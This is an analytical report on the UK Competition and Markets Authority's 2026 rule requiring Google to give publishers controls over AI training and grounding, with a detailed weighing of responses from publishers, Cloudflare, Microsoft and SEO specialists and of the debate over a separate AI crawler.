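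An opt-in system would wrongly treat site owners who never respond as if they had refused. The CMA says Google's index contains several billion websites, and many of their owners would never see a banner in Search Console. A useful guide to repairing an old washing machine could disappear from AI answers because its author had stopped maintaining the site, even if they had no objection to its being used.

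In *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, Cooper and Arnao (2026) of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects technology research with policy, pointed out that libraries, archives and scientific repositories also depend on Google to reach people, but often have no bargaining power and no commercial reason to compete with it. They warned the CMA against solving the largest commercial publishers' problems at the expense of everyone else. They weren't discussing opt-in, but a default chosen to strengthen newspapers' bargaining position could have that effect.

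### Payment on fair terms

The CMA said in January that it would take no further action on payment for at least 12 months. DMG Media replied that this was too slow, since the regulator had already examined the question at length in 2020 and 2021. It wanted the CMA to at least start designing a payment rule immediately. Otherwise, it argued, the CMA might spend a year finding out that the opt-out didn't work, and then at least another year preparing a replacement.

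The BBC also wanted work on payment to proceed in parallel. According to the CMA, the consumer group Which? wanted the same, although the group's own summary, Gibson's *The CMA's consultation on Google search conduct requirements*, supported the January proposals as important first steps. The Music Publishers Association put licensing ahead of any technical control. It feared that a switch for refusing permission might replace the legal duty to obtain a licence.

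The News Media Association argued that a right to refuse isn't enough. Publishers have always been able to leave Google Search altogether, but this has never helped them negotiate payment, because Google is too important to leave. DMG Media feared that AI Overviews and AI Mode would soon become equally hard to refuse. Both also pointed out that an opt-out from AI features doesn't address payment for ordinary search results.

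The comparison with leaving Search is only partly convincing, because a publisher that leaves the AI features loses only the visits that come through them, rather than all its visits from Google. A threat to leave the AI features is therefore much more credible than a threat to leave Search, at least as long as ordinary results still bring most of the traffic.

There is also a case for introducing the opt-out before a payment rule. Until publishers can refuse, nobody can see what Google would pay to keep them, so a regulator would have to estimate a fair price with little evidence. Once they can refuse, the deals they reach with Google, or the lack of them, would provide some evidence. But this is mainly an argument against setting a price early, and a weak one against DMG Media's request that the CMA do the preparatory work in the meantime.

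Several publishers also wanted to control resale. Google sells other companies access to search results through an API, a connection that lets one program request data from another. DMG Media said that AI developers could use the ranked links and snippets to ground their own answers. A newspaper might refuse to let Google ground Gemini's answers on its articles, and Google could still earn money when another company's assistant used them. The News Media Association and Guardian Media Group wanted Google to get explicit permission before any such sale. It is hard to tell how common this is because the published version of DMG Media's response redacts its example of an intermediary.

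### AI Overviews without AI Mode

DMG Media wanted publishers to be able to accept AI Overviews and refuse AI Mode, or the reverse. It said the two features send different shares of their users to publishers' sites and credit sources differently. It also accused Google of having long tied products publishers can't avoid to products they would rather refuse. The PPA shared this concern about bundling, according to the CMA.

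DMG Media thought this should be technically easy because Microsoft already reports how publishers' pages perform in its AI answers, though reporting on a feature is different from letting a site opt out of it. Guardian Media Group was less impressed by Microsoft's report, which counts citations but not clicks.

The best objection to separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode is Google's claim that the two features are merging. Guardian Media Group gave some evidence for this when it noted that follow-up questions in an AI Overview now lead automatically into AI Mode. But it concluded instead that Google should rank its own AI features fairly against ordinary links, since an opt-out would do little for a site whose link was far down the page.

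The Guardian also wanted data to help publishers decide whether to opt out, in particular how often people click an ordinary link with and without an AI Overview above it. For comparison, it sent the CMA a page from Ophan, its in-house tool that shows staff how each article is performing.

### Training without grounding, or grounding without training

Google had objected that publishers who accepted grounding but refused training would be free-riding. The News Media Association gave a practical reason for separating the two uses. Newspapers buy many articles and photographs from freelancers and agencies, often under contracts that restrict reuse beyond ordinary online publication. If a newspaper had only one control for all AI uses, it might have to refuse them all to avoid breaching those contracts.

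The association also expected Google to be more willing to pay for grounding than for training. If Google paid one publisher for training data, others would demand the same, so it might resist setting a precedent. Separate controls would let publishers negotiate over grounding in Gemini without first settling the dispute over training. This is plausible, but none of the responses included a price that Google had offered for either.

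Cooper and Arnao thought the problem was the distinction between grounding and training itself. If Google fetches a page to ground one answer, then stores the text and reuses it for later questions, it isn't clear whether the later uses count as grounding. Some newer techniques also blur the line by combining document retrieval with changes to the model. The draft rule defined neither term, so Google might be able to describe a disputed use as whichever one the publisher had allowed.

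They suggested controls over results that publishers can see for themselves: whether Google quotes a page word for word, how much it shows, and whether it links back. They took this approach from discussions at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One draft there limits the "search" category to links with verbatim excerpts. An AI Overview that paraphrased a restaurant review would fall outside that category even if it linked to the review.

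Publishers could check such a control far more easily than one over grounding. But training leaves no visible trace on the results page, so this approach doesn't cover one of the uses that publishers most wanted to sell. Cooper and Arnao accept that it is an open question whether publishers could trust any control over these hidden uses, and say such a control would need much more detailed oversight than exists now.

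The BBC supported separate choices for each purpose but warned that controls could become so burdensome that the choice was illusory. It has to manage its content across many AI companies' systems, not just Google's, and wanted a standard format that would work at scale. This complicates the publishers' position, because every extra distinction gives them more bargaining power in theory but also adds to their work.

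### Control of fine-tuning

Publishers objected that the draft left out fine-tuning inside Search, partly because fine-tuning has lasting effects on a model. DMG Media argued that fine-tuning could teach a model to imitate the style, editorial judgement and presentation that a newspaper had spent years developing, and that Google should pay for this.

Publishers also feared that Google would use fine-tuning to get around an opt-out from grounding. If it fine-tuned its models often enough, it might not need to retrieve a newspaper's current pages. The News Media Association suggested that the CMA's attribution rules could encourage this, because Google might prefer a method that left it fewer specific sources to credit.

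This seems unlikely for breaking news, because Google would have to update the model each time a story changed, when it could retrieve the latest version instead. None of the five responses gave an example of Google doing this. Guardian Media Group claimed that fine-tuning was becoming more frequent, but it cited a post from a Microsoft developer blog, which is weak evidence about Google Search. The worry is more reasonable for material that changes slowly, such as recipes and consumer advice, and the association was right that news publishers produce a lot of it.

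Google's main objection was that a site that refused fine-tuning might rank lower unless Google built duplicate models. Guardian Media Group noticed that Google had spoken of having to "maintain the hard distinction" between models that write and models that rank. It argued that this wording implied the models were already separate, so merging them would be Google's choice. However, the wording of one sentence can't establish how Google's systems work. The News Media Association more usefully suggested that the CMA test Google's claim instead of assuming it was true.

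### Withheld pages in open datasets

The draft let Google use open-source datasets containing pages a publisher had withheld, as long as those pages had been obtained legally. DMG Media was most concerned about Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Google built a dataset called C4 from a filtered version of it, and other groups have made their own. So even if a newspaper persuades one archive to delete its articles, several others may still hold them. The Financial Times added that publishers could not rely on assurances that their articles would be deleted.

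The publishers proposed different solutions:

- DMG Media wanted the datasets to meet the standards of UK copyright law, even if someone had compiled them in a country with looser rules. Failing that, Google should at least have to make reasonable checks.
- The News Media Association wanted Google to remove withheld pages from a dataset before using it, including copies from pirate sites.
- Guardian Media Group wanted to stop Google from using a publisher's content from any outside dataset for a purpose that the publisher had refused, whether or not the dataset was legal.

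The CMA objected that open datasets are available to anyone. If Google had to ignore an article in Common Crawl, its competitors could still train on the same copy. The News Media Association had anticipated this objection and argued that Google would not be disadvantaged, because it could use the rest of the dataset. Access to the rest reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, particularly if many publishers opt out.

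Google can easily filter out pages that carry a newspaper's own web address. Articles that another site has copied and edited are harder to find, so the association's rule on pirate copies would probably have worked less well.

### Three months instead of six

The News Media Association and Guardian Media Group wanted to give Google three months to comply, and the Financial Times also thought six months was too long. They argued that Google could adapt systems it already had, such as robots.txt, Google-Extended and Search Console. Guardian Media Group added that Google had had time to prepare because the CMA had published its plans in June 2025.

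But the same publishers wanted a separate control for each use, which they could apply to single pages. They also wanted these controls in Google-Extended as well as Search. Each addition would give Google more to build and test. Their argument is stronger for a simple site-wide switch, which Google began testing on 3 June, a little over three months after the consultation closed. Google had started planning that switch earlier, however, so the timing doesn't show that it could have built everything the publishers wanted in three months.

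### What SEO specialists feared

On 28 January, Schwartz asked followers on X whether they would block Google from using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2026), 33.2% said yes, 41.9% said no and 24.9% weren't sure. Among those who answered yes or no, about 44% said they would block Google.

The poll had just over 350 responses, and Schwartz wished there had been more. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and these respondents were people who saw the question on X and chose to answer. Some may not have owned a site, and a hobby blogger's vote counted as much as that of someone who managed a national newspaper's search traffic. Respondents also didn't know what the control would look like. The poll is decent evidence that opinion in the SEO trade was divided, but it doesn't reliably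 show how many sites would opt out.

Schwartz made much the same point on Search Engine Land, another trade site, writing that the true number would remain unknown until the control existed. He expected more sites to opt out if doing so was easy, and advised owners to test the effects themselves.

Publishers' existing choices suggest that the consequences of blocking a crawler strongly influence whether they do it. Press Gazette found that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler or setting for AI training, according to Search Engine Land. Cooper and Arnao cite research in which the share of sites blocking Googlebot was in the very low single digits, or below 1% in some samples. The figures cover different groups of sites and aren't directly comparable, but the gap makes sense because blocking Googlebot puts a site's place in ordinary search results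 at risk, while blocking AI training doesn't.

SEO specialists worried that the new opt-out would also make sites less visible. *Google Letting Sites Opt Out of AI Search Is Not a Feature*, a post by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, presents the decision as a choice between control and relevance. A Search Engine Land column published after the control arrived argues that if the travel company Expedia opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company. Agencies that sell visibility stand to gain from this argument, but the basic point is right, since a site that opts out does disappear from the AI features.

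Two other polls were about AI Mode replacing Search, though neither covered opting out. In an earlier poll of 276 people by Joe Youngblood, 45% were "Scared out of my mind" at the prospect, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll*. In May 2026, 66% of those who answered Schwartz's LinkedIn poll thought it wouldn't happen, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *66% Of SEOs Say AI Mode Won't Replace Google Search* (2026). People who expect AI Mode to replace Search have more reason to stay in AI Mode, however much they dislike it.

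### Sites that want to appear

News publishers and SEO specialists disagree largely because the sites they work for sell different things. Suppose a newspaper tests ten mattresses and an AI Overview repeats its verdict. The reader may no longer need the article, and without the visit the newspaper loses advertising revenue. The maker of the winning mattress gains even if nobody clicks, because the reader has learned its name. That company would be foolish to opt out, and its SEO consultant would probably advise against it.

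Many news publishers didn't want to opt out of Google's AI search features entirely. The News Media Association supported page-level controls so that a newspaper could keep its most valuable articles out of these features while the rest continued to attract readers.

Not every company with something else to sell sided with the SEO specialists either. According to the CMA, Trainline, which sells rail tickets, wanted separate choices over training, fine-tuning and grounding. Trainline and the travel site Skyscanner also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some respondents who asked for these figures hoped to tailor their content to each feature with them, which only makes sense for a site that intends to appear there.

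The BBC had a different interest because in the UK it relies mainly on a licence fee rather than advertising. It said its research showed that people gave it significant credit for its work when they used its own services, and that this credit affected their willingness to pay the fee. It therefore wanted AI answers to carry its logo and a link to its site, and said anything less should not count as sufficient attribution.

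## Should Google have to use a separate crawler for AI?

Many publishers didn't want to depend on a control that Google runs. They asked the CMA for crawler separation, a rule requiring Google to collect pages for AI with a different crawler from the one it uses for ordinary search. The CMA provisionally rejected this in January 2026 and confirmed its decision in June, because it thought better controls would work about as well and cost less.

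### One fetch or two

Suppose a walking site publishes a report on the state of a mountain path. When Googlebot requests the page, the site's server sends it and logs the time and the crawler's name. Google may then rank the page, ground an AI Overview on it or train a model on it. The log can't show which of these Google does, because Google decides that inside its own systems.

The CMA considered a proposal to give Google three crawlers, one for the search index, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding. Each would request pages under its own name, so a website could allow the search crawler and block the other two. The site's log would record each attempt.

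The site could refuse in robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore that file. A firewall is stronger because it blocks unwanted requests before they reach the page. If Google used separate crawlers, a site could block the AI one this way without losing its ordinary search listings.

If Google used a separate crawler for AI, its search crawler would still download the path report, because Google needs the text to rank the page. The site's owner couldn't tell from the log whether Google later passed that copy to an AI model. The CMA therefore said that separation would need further rules to stop Google from recombining the data or using it for wider purposes. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, added that crawling is only one of five ways the CMA had found Google gathering publishers' content.

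### How OpenAI and Microsoft do it

Supporters of separation often cite OpenAI as a model. Documentation from OpenAI lists four programs that visit websites:

- OAI-SearchBot collects pages for search answers in ChatGPT.
- GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models.
- ChatGPT-User opens a page in response to something a user has asked. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits.
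- OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit.

A site can allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot. If it allows both, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both search and training, so even with separate crawler names, a site can't always tell what a visit was for.

OpenAI's system also doesn't let publishers keep a page's ranking while withholding its text from the written answer, which is the choice they most wanted from Google. It does separate training from search. But a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, although ChatGPT may still show a navigational link to it.

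Microsoft is a poor example of a company with separate crawlers for search and AI. Its Bingbot crawls for both, according to Palmieri and Hufnagel in *Google’s AI advantage*, a post on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, although the Association of Online Publishers told the CMA that Microsoft and OpenAI both operate separate crawlers. In its response to the CMA, Microsoft (2026) pointed instead to page tags, introduced in September 2023, that let sites opt out of AI uses. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Bing's support for a training opt-out through robots.txt was still pending in September 2026.

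### The case for separation

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up millions of websites, campaigned hardest for a separate crawler. After the CMA designated Google in October 2025, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, flew to London to argue for it, according to Digiday's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince*. In its consultation response, Cloudflare (2026) called separation "the only viable technical solution" for giving publishers real choice.

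Its main argument is that separate crawlers would let publishers block the AI crawler themselves, using any tool they like, whereas the CMA's controls depend on Google to carry out publishers' instructions. Publishers would also have their own record of Google's visits, so they wouldn't have to rely on reports whose detail, format and timing Google largely decides. Guardian Media Group likewise wanted to see the purpose of each crawler in real time.

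Cloudflare also expects a separate AI crawler to help a licensing market develop, because a site that can block a crawler can charge for access. Cloudflare argues that Google has little reason to pay for pages it already gets free through Googlebot, and that its competitors are reluctant to pay for what Google gets free.

This argument is only partly convincing. If Google obeys an opt-out setting, it loses the same page it would lose if a firewall blocked it, so the publisher has the same thing to sell. Separate crawlers would mainly make selling easier, because software could admit or refuse each visit automatically and the publisher wouldn't have to trust Google as much.

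Cloudflare supported its case with data from its own network. In December 2025 and January 2026, Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many unique pages as GPTBot, 3.3 times as many as Bingbot and 167 times as many as the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare attributes Google's lead to publishers' fear of blocking Googlebot. Palmieri and Hufnagel report that among customers using Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many websites blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot.

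The blocking figures are good evidence that sites feel unable to refuse Google. The reach figures are weaker evidence because they also depend on how much each company chooses to crawl. Few sites block Bingbot, yet it reached only slightly more than half as many pages as GPTBot, which many sites block. Googlebot's lead over Perplexity's crawler probably depends more on the size of the two companies' operations than on whether sites allow them.

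Cloudflare has a large commercial interest in the outcome. It sells tools that block AI crawlers, and Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray with a “Content Signals Policy”* mentions its scheme for charging crawlers per visit. These products are of little use against Google while a site has to admit Googlebot. Cloudflare also supplies network services to most major AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Cloudflare calls for UK action on Google’s AI crawlers*, and those companies compete with Google. These interests don't make its argument about control wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with its claim that separation would be technically straightforward.

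Others with less commercial interest in the issue also wanted separate crawlers. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a response to the CMA from academics, reports that several participants at a CMA roundtable in February doubted that an opt-out would work and preferred separation.

### What would it cost?

Google called separation an extreme structural remedy. It estimated its direct costs at more than £150 million a year over five years, though the CMA withheld the exact figure. These costs would cover a second index, the systems that feed it, limits on which Google products could access it, and the ongoing crawling and storing of pages a second time.

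Google also estimated that retraining its models only on pages collected by the AI crawler might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It put the cost to publishers, website hosts and delivery networks at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, including the effects of slower innovation. But it told the CMA that its estimates were "directional only" because such costs are very hard to forecast.

The CMA made its own rough estimate of what a separate AI crawler would cost websites. OpenAI's crawlers had been running at about 30% of Googlebot's scale, so the CMA assumed that the new crawler would add 30% to Google's crawling. Google's index contains about 100 million gigabytes. If the new crawler fetched the equivalent of 30% of that every month, websites would send it 360 million gigabytes a year. At $0.12 per gigabyte, this would cost them about $43 million. The CMA converted this to pounds,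 assumed no cost in the first year and discounted the later years, which gave around £25 million a year. Doubling the amount of data gave £50 million.

The price is probably higher than many sites pay, because it is what Google's cloud business charges for small amounts of data sent from Europe to North America. Even at that price, £50 million spread over hundreds of billions of pages is well under a tenth of a penny per page. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group told the CMA that a second crawler wouldn't materially increase the load on their own servers, which is very likely true. The CMA replied that tiny costs add up across the whole web.

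On Google's side of the argument, the CMA estimated that the extra crawling would use electricity worth £30 million to £45 million a year, based on multiplying the Common Crawl archive's electricity use by about 15,000. The CMA called the estimate "highly illustrative", and it shows little more than that a second crawl of the web would be expensive.

Cloudflare and Google disagree about cost partly because they have different remedies in mind. Cloudflare says separation would mostly require Google to use different names for its requests, such as "Googlebot-search" and "Googlebot-train". Google estimated the cost of a second index. New names would be cheap, but they wouldn't keep the search copies away from Google's AI systems. A second index would separate the two uses more firmly, but it would cost much more.

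OpenAI's practice suggests that Google could use separate crawler names but fetch a page only once when a site accepts both uses. The CMA assumed that Google would have to fetch such pages twice. In June it considered whether Google could share other infrastructure between the crawlers and said the cost of duplicated crawling would remain, but it didn't discuss sharing the fetched pages. If Google could share them, much of the extra load would disappear. Sites that accepted both uses would lose the separate log entries, but they need them least.

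Microsoft also called separation disproportionate. It warned that fetching the same content several times would raise infrastructure, energy and bandwidth costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Microsoft's opposition is notable because the company competes with Google and, in the same response, urged the CMA to act against Google's deals for default positions on devices and browsers. But Microsoft also runs a combined crawler, so it would be at risk if separation became the norm. The CMA's rule would have applied only to Google, which weakens Microsoft's point about new companies.

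### Why the CMA chose controls

The CMA concluded in June that separation and improved controls were "comparably effective". That left it to choose whichever was less burdensome.

The CMA's best argument is that under either system, somebody has to check what happens inside Google. If the walking site blocks an AI crawler, Google still has the path report from its search crawler, just as it would if the site used a control instead. Cloudflare's firewall can't stop Google from using that copy for AI, so the site relies on Google not to do so and on the regulator to find out if it does.

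The CMA is less convincing when it treats the remaining differences as unimportant. It accepted that separate crawlers might give publishers more data and support outside tools and marketplaces, but said publishers didn't need these to make informed decisions about their content. That may be true for a publisher that only wants to leave AI Overviews, but one that wants to charge for each use, or doesn't believe Google's reports, would still be better off with separate crawlers. The two remedies are comparable for the CMA's aim, which did not include giving publishers a block they could enforce themselves.

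The CMA had estimated that controls would cost no more than £40 million a year, while Google estimated that separation would cost more than £150 million. Google's estimate is above even the CMA's high estimate of the publisher rule's measurable benefits, £111 million. Outsiders can't check Google's figure, and the CMA's illustrations are rough, but they all indicate that separation would cost more than controls. This is almost certainly true if separation involves a second full crawl, but much less certain for the cheaper version of separation.

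Supporters of separation replied that Google already runs many crawlers. Palmieri and Hufnagel counted nearly 20 besides Googlebot. In November 2026, Google documented a dozen more programs that fetch pages (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Pageburst & 11 Other Existing Bots To Its Crawler Docs*). Google described them as "existing high-volume clients" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google documents a number of previously undocumented Google crawlers and fetchers*).

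The CMA had answered in June that Google's other crawlers were too small for a useful comparison. It said that Googlebot made up about 50% of web crawling in May 2025, Googlebot-Image 3.3% and Google's other crawlers 4.3%. These figures come from a weak source, a blog post by Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software. In its footnote, the CMA dates the post to May 2026 but says it read the post in April.

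In January the CMA used Cloudflare data that put Google's crawlers at 45% of crawl requests, though the two sources may not be independent. But the comparison doesn't need precise figures, because even if Googlebot's share were only 25%, it would be more than seven times as large as Googlebot-Image's. The existing crawlers therefore don't prove that a second crawl of the whole web would be cheap, though they suggest that Google wouldn't have to build everything again. *Explaining Googlebot* (Rijo, 2026) supports this by describing Googlebot as one client on a shared fetching platform.

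### Signals instead of separate crawlers

After the decision, Cloudflare used its own network to put pressure on operators of combined crawlers. In July 2026 it sorted crawlers into search, agent and training categories, with new defaults from 15 September. Search Engine Journal warned that sites blocking training crawlers might unintentionally block Googlebot too.

On 15 September, however, Cloudflare introduced a way around this, a setting that lets a site refuse AI training and stay visible in search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the setting as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Combined crawlers keep their access for search, and Google and Apple honour the refusal of training. Cloudflare had told the CMA that relying on a crawler's owner to respect a site's choice was inadequate, but it accepted that arrangement for training. It may have done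 so only because no regulator had forced Google to separate its crawlers.

Other companies are also moving towards signals that state how a page may be used, whichever crawler fetches it. On 30 October, OpenAI said it would support a common robots.txt signal for refusing AI training across several companies, according to Search Engine World. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), a draft internet standard by engineers at Google and Mozilla, would let a site send its preferences along with the page. With such signals, a site states its preferences only once and gets no extra crawler visits, but it can't stop a company from ignoring them.

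Site owners already seem to use settings and separate crawlers in similar ways. TechnologyChecker, a vendor's blog, analysed Cloudflare data on 4,242 robots.txt files from 28 September 2026. Files that blocked GPTBot outnumbered those that allowed it by 1.6 to 1. The ratio was similar, at 1.38 to 1, for Google-Extended, which is a setting and not a crawler. Slightly more files allowed OAI-SearchBot than blocked it. Many owners evidently distinguish training from search without needing a separate crawler, although the files don't show whether owners trust Google to respect their choice.

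## What did the regulator finally require?

The CMA decided against a separate crawler, which left publishers relying on controls that Google runs, so a lot depends on how the CMA worded Google's duties. The Publisher Conduct Requirement of 3 June 2026 has nine numbered paragraphs. *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's web page about the rule, lists five duties. Google must give publishers controls over the use of their content, explain how it uses that content, supply data on how people engage with it, credit it accurately, and explain how it does so. The full text of the requirement also bans Google from getting around a publisher's choice and from punishing a publisher for making it.

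Interpretative notes explain what the CMA expects in practice. Google still has some freedom to depart from them, so a duty is harder to avoid when the CMA puts it in the rule itself. These are the main changes from the January draft:

| Subject | January draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Search's AI features | No control | Control required, including over fine-tuning |
| Directory-level and page-level choice | In the notes | In the rule |
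| Display of opted-out pages in ordinary results | No difference allowed | No adverse change made because of the opt-out |
| UK connection | The site is available to Google users in the UK | Google shows the AI output to someone in the UK |
| Retaliation abroad | No specific protection | Banned |
| Sources Google must credit | Those making a "significant contribution" | No such threshold |
| Factual accuracy | Explanation and metrics | Explanation only |
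| List of products each control covers | Expected | Dropped |
| First check on compliance | Independent audit | Google's own plan and reports |

### Two controls for four uses

Google can train a model on a page or ground an answer on it, and it can do either inside or outside Search. The rule entitles publishers to withhold their pages from all four uses, but it doesn't give them a separate control for each. In its notes, the CMA expects Google-Extended to cover three of them: training outside Search, grounding outside Search, and training for Search's AI features. Another control covers grounding inside Search.

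A site that uses only the grounding control therefore leaves AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google can still train models on its pages. To refuse training as well, the site also has to use Google-Extended. That control covers both training and grounding in the Gemini assistant, so the site can't refuse training and still let Gemini ground answers on its pages. A travel guide that gets useful visits from Gemini would have to give up those visits to keep its text out of future models.

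The training control applies to "the models used to generate responses" in Google's AI features. Google had told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of further fine-tuning for models it uses exclusively to generate these responses. The CMA's rule doesn't include the word "exclusively", so it appears to also cover a model that both ranks pages and writes answers, which is more than Google said it could do. Google and the CMA may yet disagree about such a model.

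For grounding inside Search, the rule entitles publishers to choose by directory or by page. A directory is a section of a site, such as all pages with addresses beginning "/recipes/". Google-Extended works through robots.txt, which suits choices by directory better than choices by page. The CMA said in January that adding easy page-level choice to Google-Extended would be more work for Google and less useful to publishers. A site may lose little by leaving Gemini altogether, but it could lose more by leaving Search's AI features because of Google's power in search.

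### No way around the choice, and no penalty

Google may not try to obtain withheld pages from another source, for example by paying another company to crawl the site. In June the CMA added the word "knowingly" to this example. Google could therefore argue that it had done nothing wrong if a supplier crawled such a site without Google's knowledge.

The final rules still ban Google from penalising opted-out pages in ranking or display, but the protection on display is narrower than in the January draft. The draft banned any difference in display that depended on the opt-out, and its notes included any change that could reduce clicks. The final notes cover only adverse changes whose purpose is to treat opted-out pages differently.

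Suppose Google added a larger picture to the ordinary links of sites that also appear in an AI Overview. Opted-out sites would not get the picture and would probably lose clicks. The draft would have prohibited this, but under the final notes Google could say that the picture was meant to help users recognise a source. In its decision, the CMA explains why it added protection abroad, but not why it narrowed the protection covering how links are displayed.

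The fair ranking rule, which the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) summarises, gives publishers some further protection. According to Google's summary of the draft, Google would have to disregard whether a publisher had opted out of AI features.

The notes still allow Google to promote the benefits of appearing in AI features and to negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls. It could, for example, pay a newspaper not to opt out. This fits the CMA's aim of strengthening publishers' bargaining position, since a ban on such deals would make it hard for publishers to charge for their consent.

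### A French page in Leeds and in Lyon

The duty only covers AI output shown to people in the UK. Suppose a French food site has a page on how long Comté cheese keeps once cut, and its owner has withheld the whole site from grounding. If someone in Leeds asks Google how long the cheese keeps, Google can show the page's ordinary link, but it may not base an AI Overview on the page. If someone in Lyon asks the same question, the rule doesn't stop Google from using the page.

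The rule depends on where the user is, whatever the nationality of the site or the user. It therefore covers a visitor from Lyon while in Leeds, but not a Leeds resident on holiday in Lyon. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location a user's device reports. The duty to credit sources works the same way. If the French site had not opted out, Google would have to take reasonable steps to credit it in the answer shown in Leeds, but not in the one shown in Lyon.

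The January draft was less clear about this. It protected any site available to Google Search users in the UK, and Google warned that it could therefore also cover foreign publishers' content in answers shown outside the UK, such as the one in Lyon. The CMA rewrote the rule to depend on where the user is.

The regulator had a good reason to keep foreign sites in the rule. If only British sites could opt out, Google could replace their pages with those of foreign competitors, and readers might move to those sites. Under the final rule, all sites have the same choice about answers shown in the UK.

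But the rule alone doesn't let British publishers withhold pages from AI answers shown to readers abroad. The CMA says UK publishers appear to earn a clear majority of their revenue from UK users, but it notes that the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas and the Independent about 25% in the United States.

Google can take a user's location into account fairly easily in grounding, because grounding happens when the user asks a question. This is harder with training, since a single model may answer users in both the UK and France. To keep a French site's text out of the model that answers UK users, Google would have to exclude it for users in France too or use separate models. The CMA expected the extra cost to be modest, partly because Google-Extended already works worldwide.

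The ban on penalties also covers output shown outside the UK. The CMA recognised that publishers might fear retaliation elsewhere, so Google may not rank the French site lower in Lyon because it opted out.

### What Google has to explain and count

Google must publish clear explanations of how it uses publishers' pages for training and grounding, and of what each control does. Because Google objected about trade secrets, the CMA let it leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but Google must tell the CMA what it has left out and why.

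Google can't leave out information merely because it might lead publishers to opt out, or because Google has never disclosed it before. This seems a reasonable compromise, although publishers won't necessarily know what is missing. The CMA also accepted Google's objection to listing every product that a control covers, so Google need only describe the services in general terms and explain the main exceptions.

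Google must report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for AI features, largely as the draft proposed, and can still combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It had argued against separate figures because people move between the two during a search, and because the figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA removed part of this explanation from its decision, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem is.

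The CMA chose the simpler of its two January options on click quality. Google must give publishers an easy way to identify visits that come from its AI features, but it doesn't have to calculate a measure of their quality. Suppose that in one month, 12 of a magazine's 400 visits from AI features lead to a subscription, compared with 100 of its 10,000 visits from ordinary results. The rates are 3% and 1%, which would support Google's claim that its AI features send better visitors, at least for this magazine. But ordinary results would still have brought in more than eight times as many subscribers.

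Google had objected that publishers already had the tools they needed and that its competitors would face no similar duty. The CMA disagreed about the tools and thought publishers would trust their own measurements more than Google's.

These figures will help publishers see what they gain from AI features, but not how many visits they lose when an AI Overview appears above their ordinary links. Guardian Media Group and the European Publishers Council, a trade body, had asked for data on these losses, but the CMA didn't add it to the requirements. Google has measured the effect in a randomised experiment. In January, the CMA reported that clicks to publishers' sites fell when Google showed an AI Overview, but it removed the percentage from the published document.

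### Credit and links

Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in its AI features and give users a clear way to reach them. It can consider users' experience, visual design and the diversity of sources. In January, the CMA said it expected to consult Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, when judging how Google had balanced these factors.

Google had objected to the draft's focus on pages that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. It warned that this focus could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, which could worsen answers and reduce publishers' clicks. The CMA agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and hard to apply, and removed it.

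It is still unclear which sources Google must credit now that the phrase is gone. The rule now refers to publishers' content in AI features and sets no threshold for how much a page must contribute, so the duty could be broader than before. But Google only has to take "reasonable steps", and it can argue that a long list of links would be bad for users.

Many publishers wanted more detailed standards, and some wanted the rule to require "prominent" attribution. The CMA refused because people can legitimately disagree about the best design, and a fixed design could prevent improvements. In the January version of its notes on the rule, it expected Google to explain how it made sources prominent enough for users to find. Neither the final rule nor its notes mention prominence. The CMA said the new wording made that part of the notes unnecessary, but a link can be clear to someone looking for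 it without being prominent.

The CMA also dropped its request for metrics on factual accuracy. Google had argued that these would reveal sensitive information to competitors, help people manipulate its systems and have no practical use for publishers. The CMA accepted that figures from Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with figures for other services. The regulator had also seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

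This addresses the concern about competition better than the one about publishers. The CMA had originally wanted the metrics to help publishers decide whether to let Google use their pages. A medical charity worried that AI Overviews misstate its advice would want to know how often they contain errors, even without figures for ChatGPT. Google must still explain how it measures accuracy and deals with errors, but it doesn't have to publish the results.

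### What the CMA refused

The CMA turned down four of the main demands for a stricter rule:

- **Separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode.** It thought these could work, but would be more burdensome for Google and might make the choice too complicated for publishers.
- **A complaints process for attribution.** Google might have to deal with complaints from a substantial share of the billions of websites in its index.
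- **An initial independent audit.** It considered Google's compliance plan and regular reports sufficient.
- **A ban on using withheld pages from open datasets.** It said that anyone can use these datasets, and that the rule was about pages Google collects by crawling.

On complaints, the CMA pointed out that users can already rate AI answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that publishers can withdraw any affected pages. Google receives hundreds of thousands of these ratings a day worldwide, but the ratings don't show whether they came from a site's owner, who knows what the page says, or from another user. In January the CMA had suggested that publishers could give a reason when they withdrew a page through Search Console, which only verified owners can use. It didn't include this in the final rule either.

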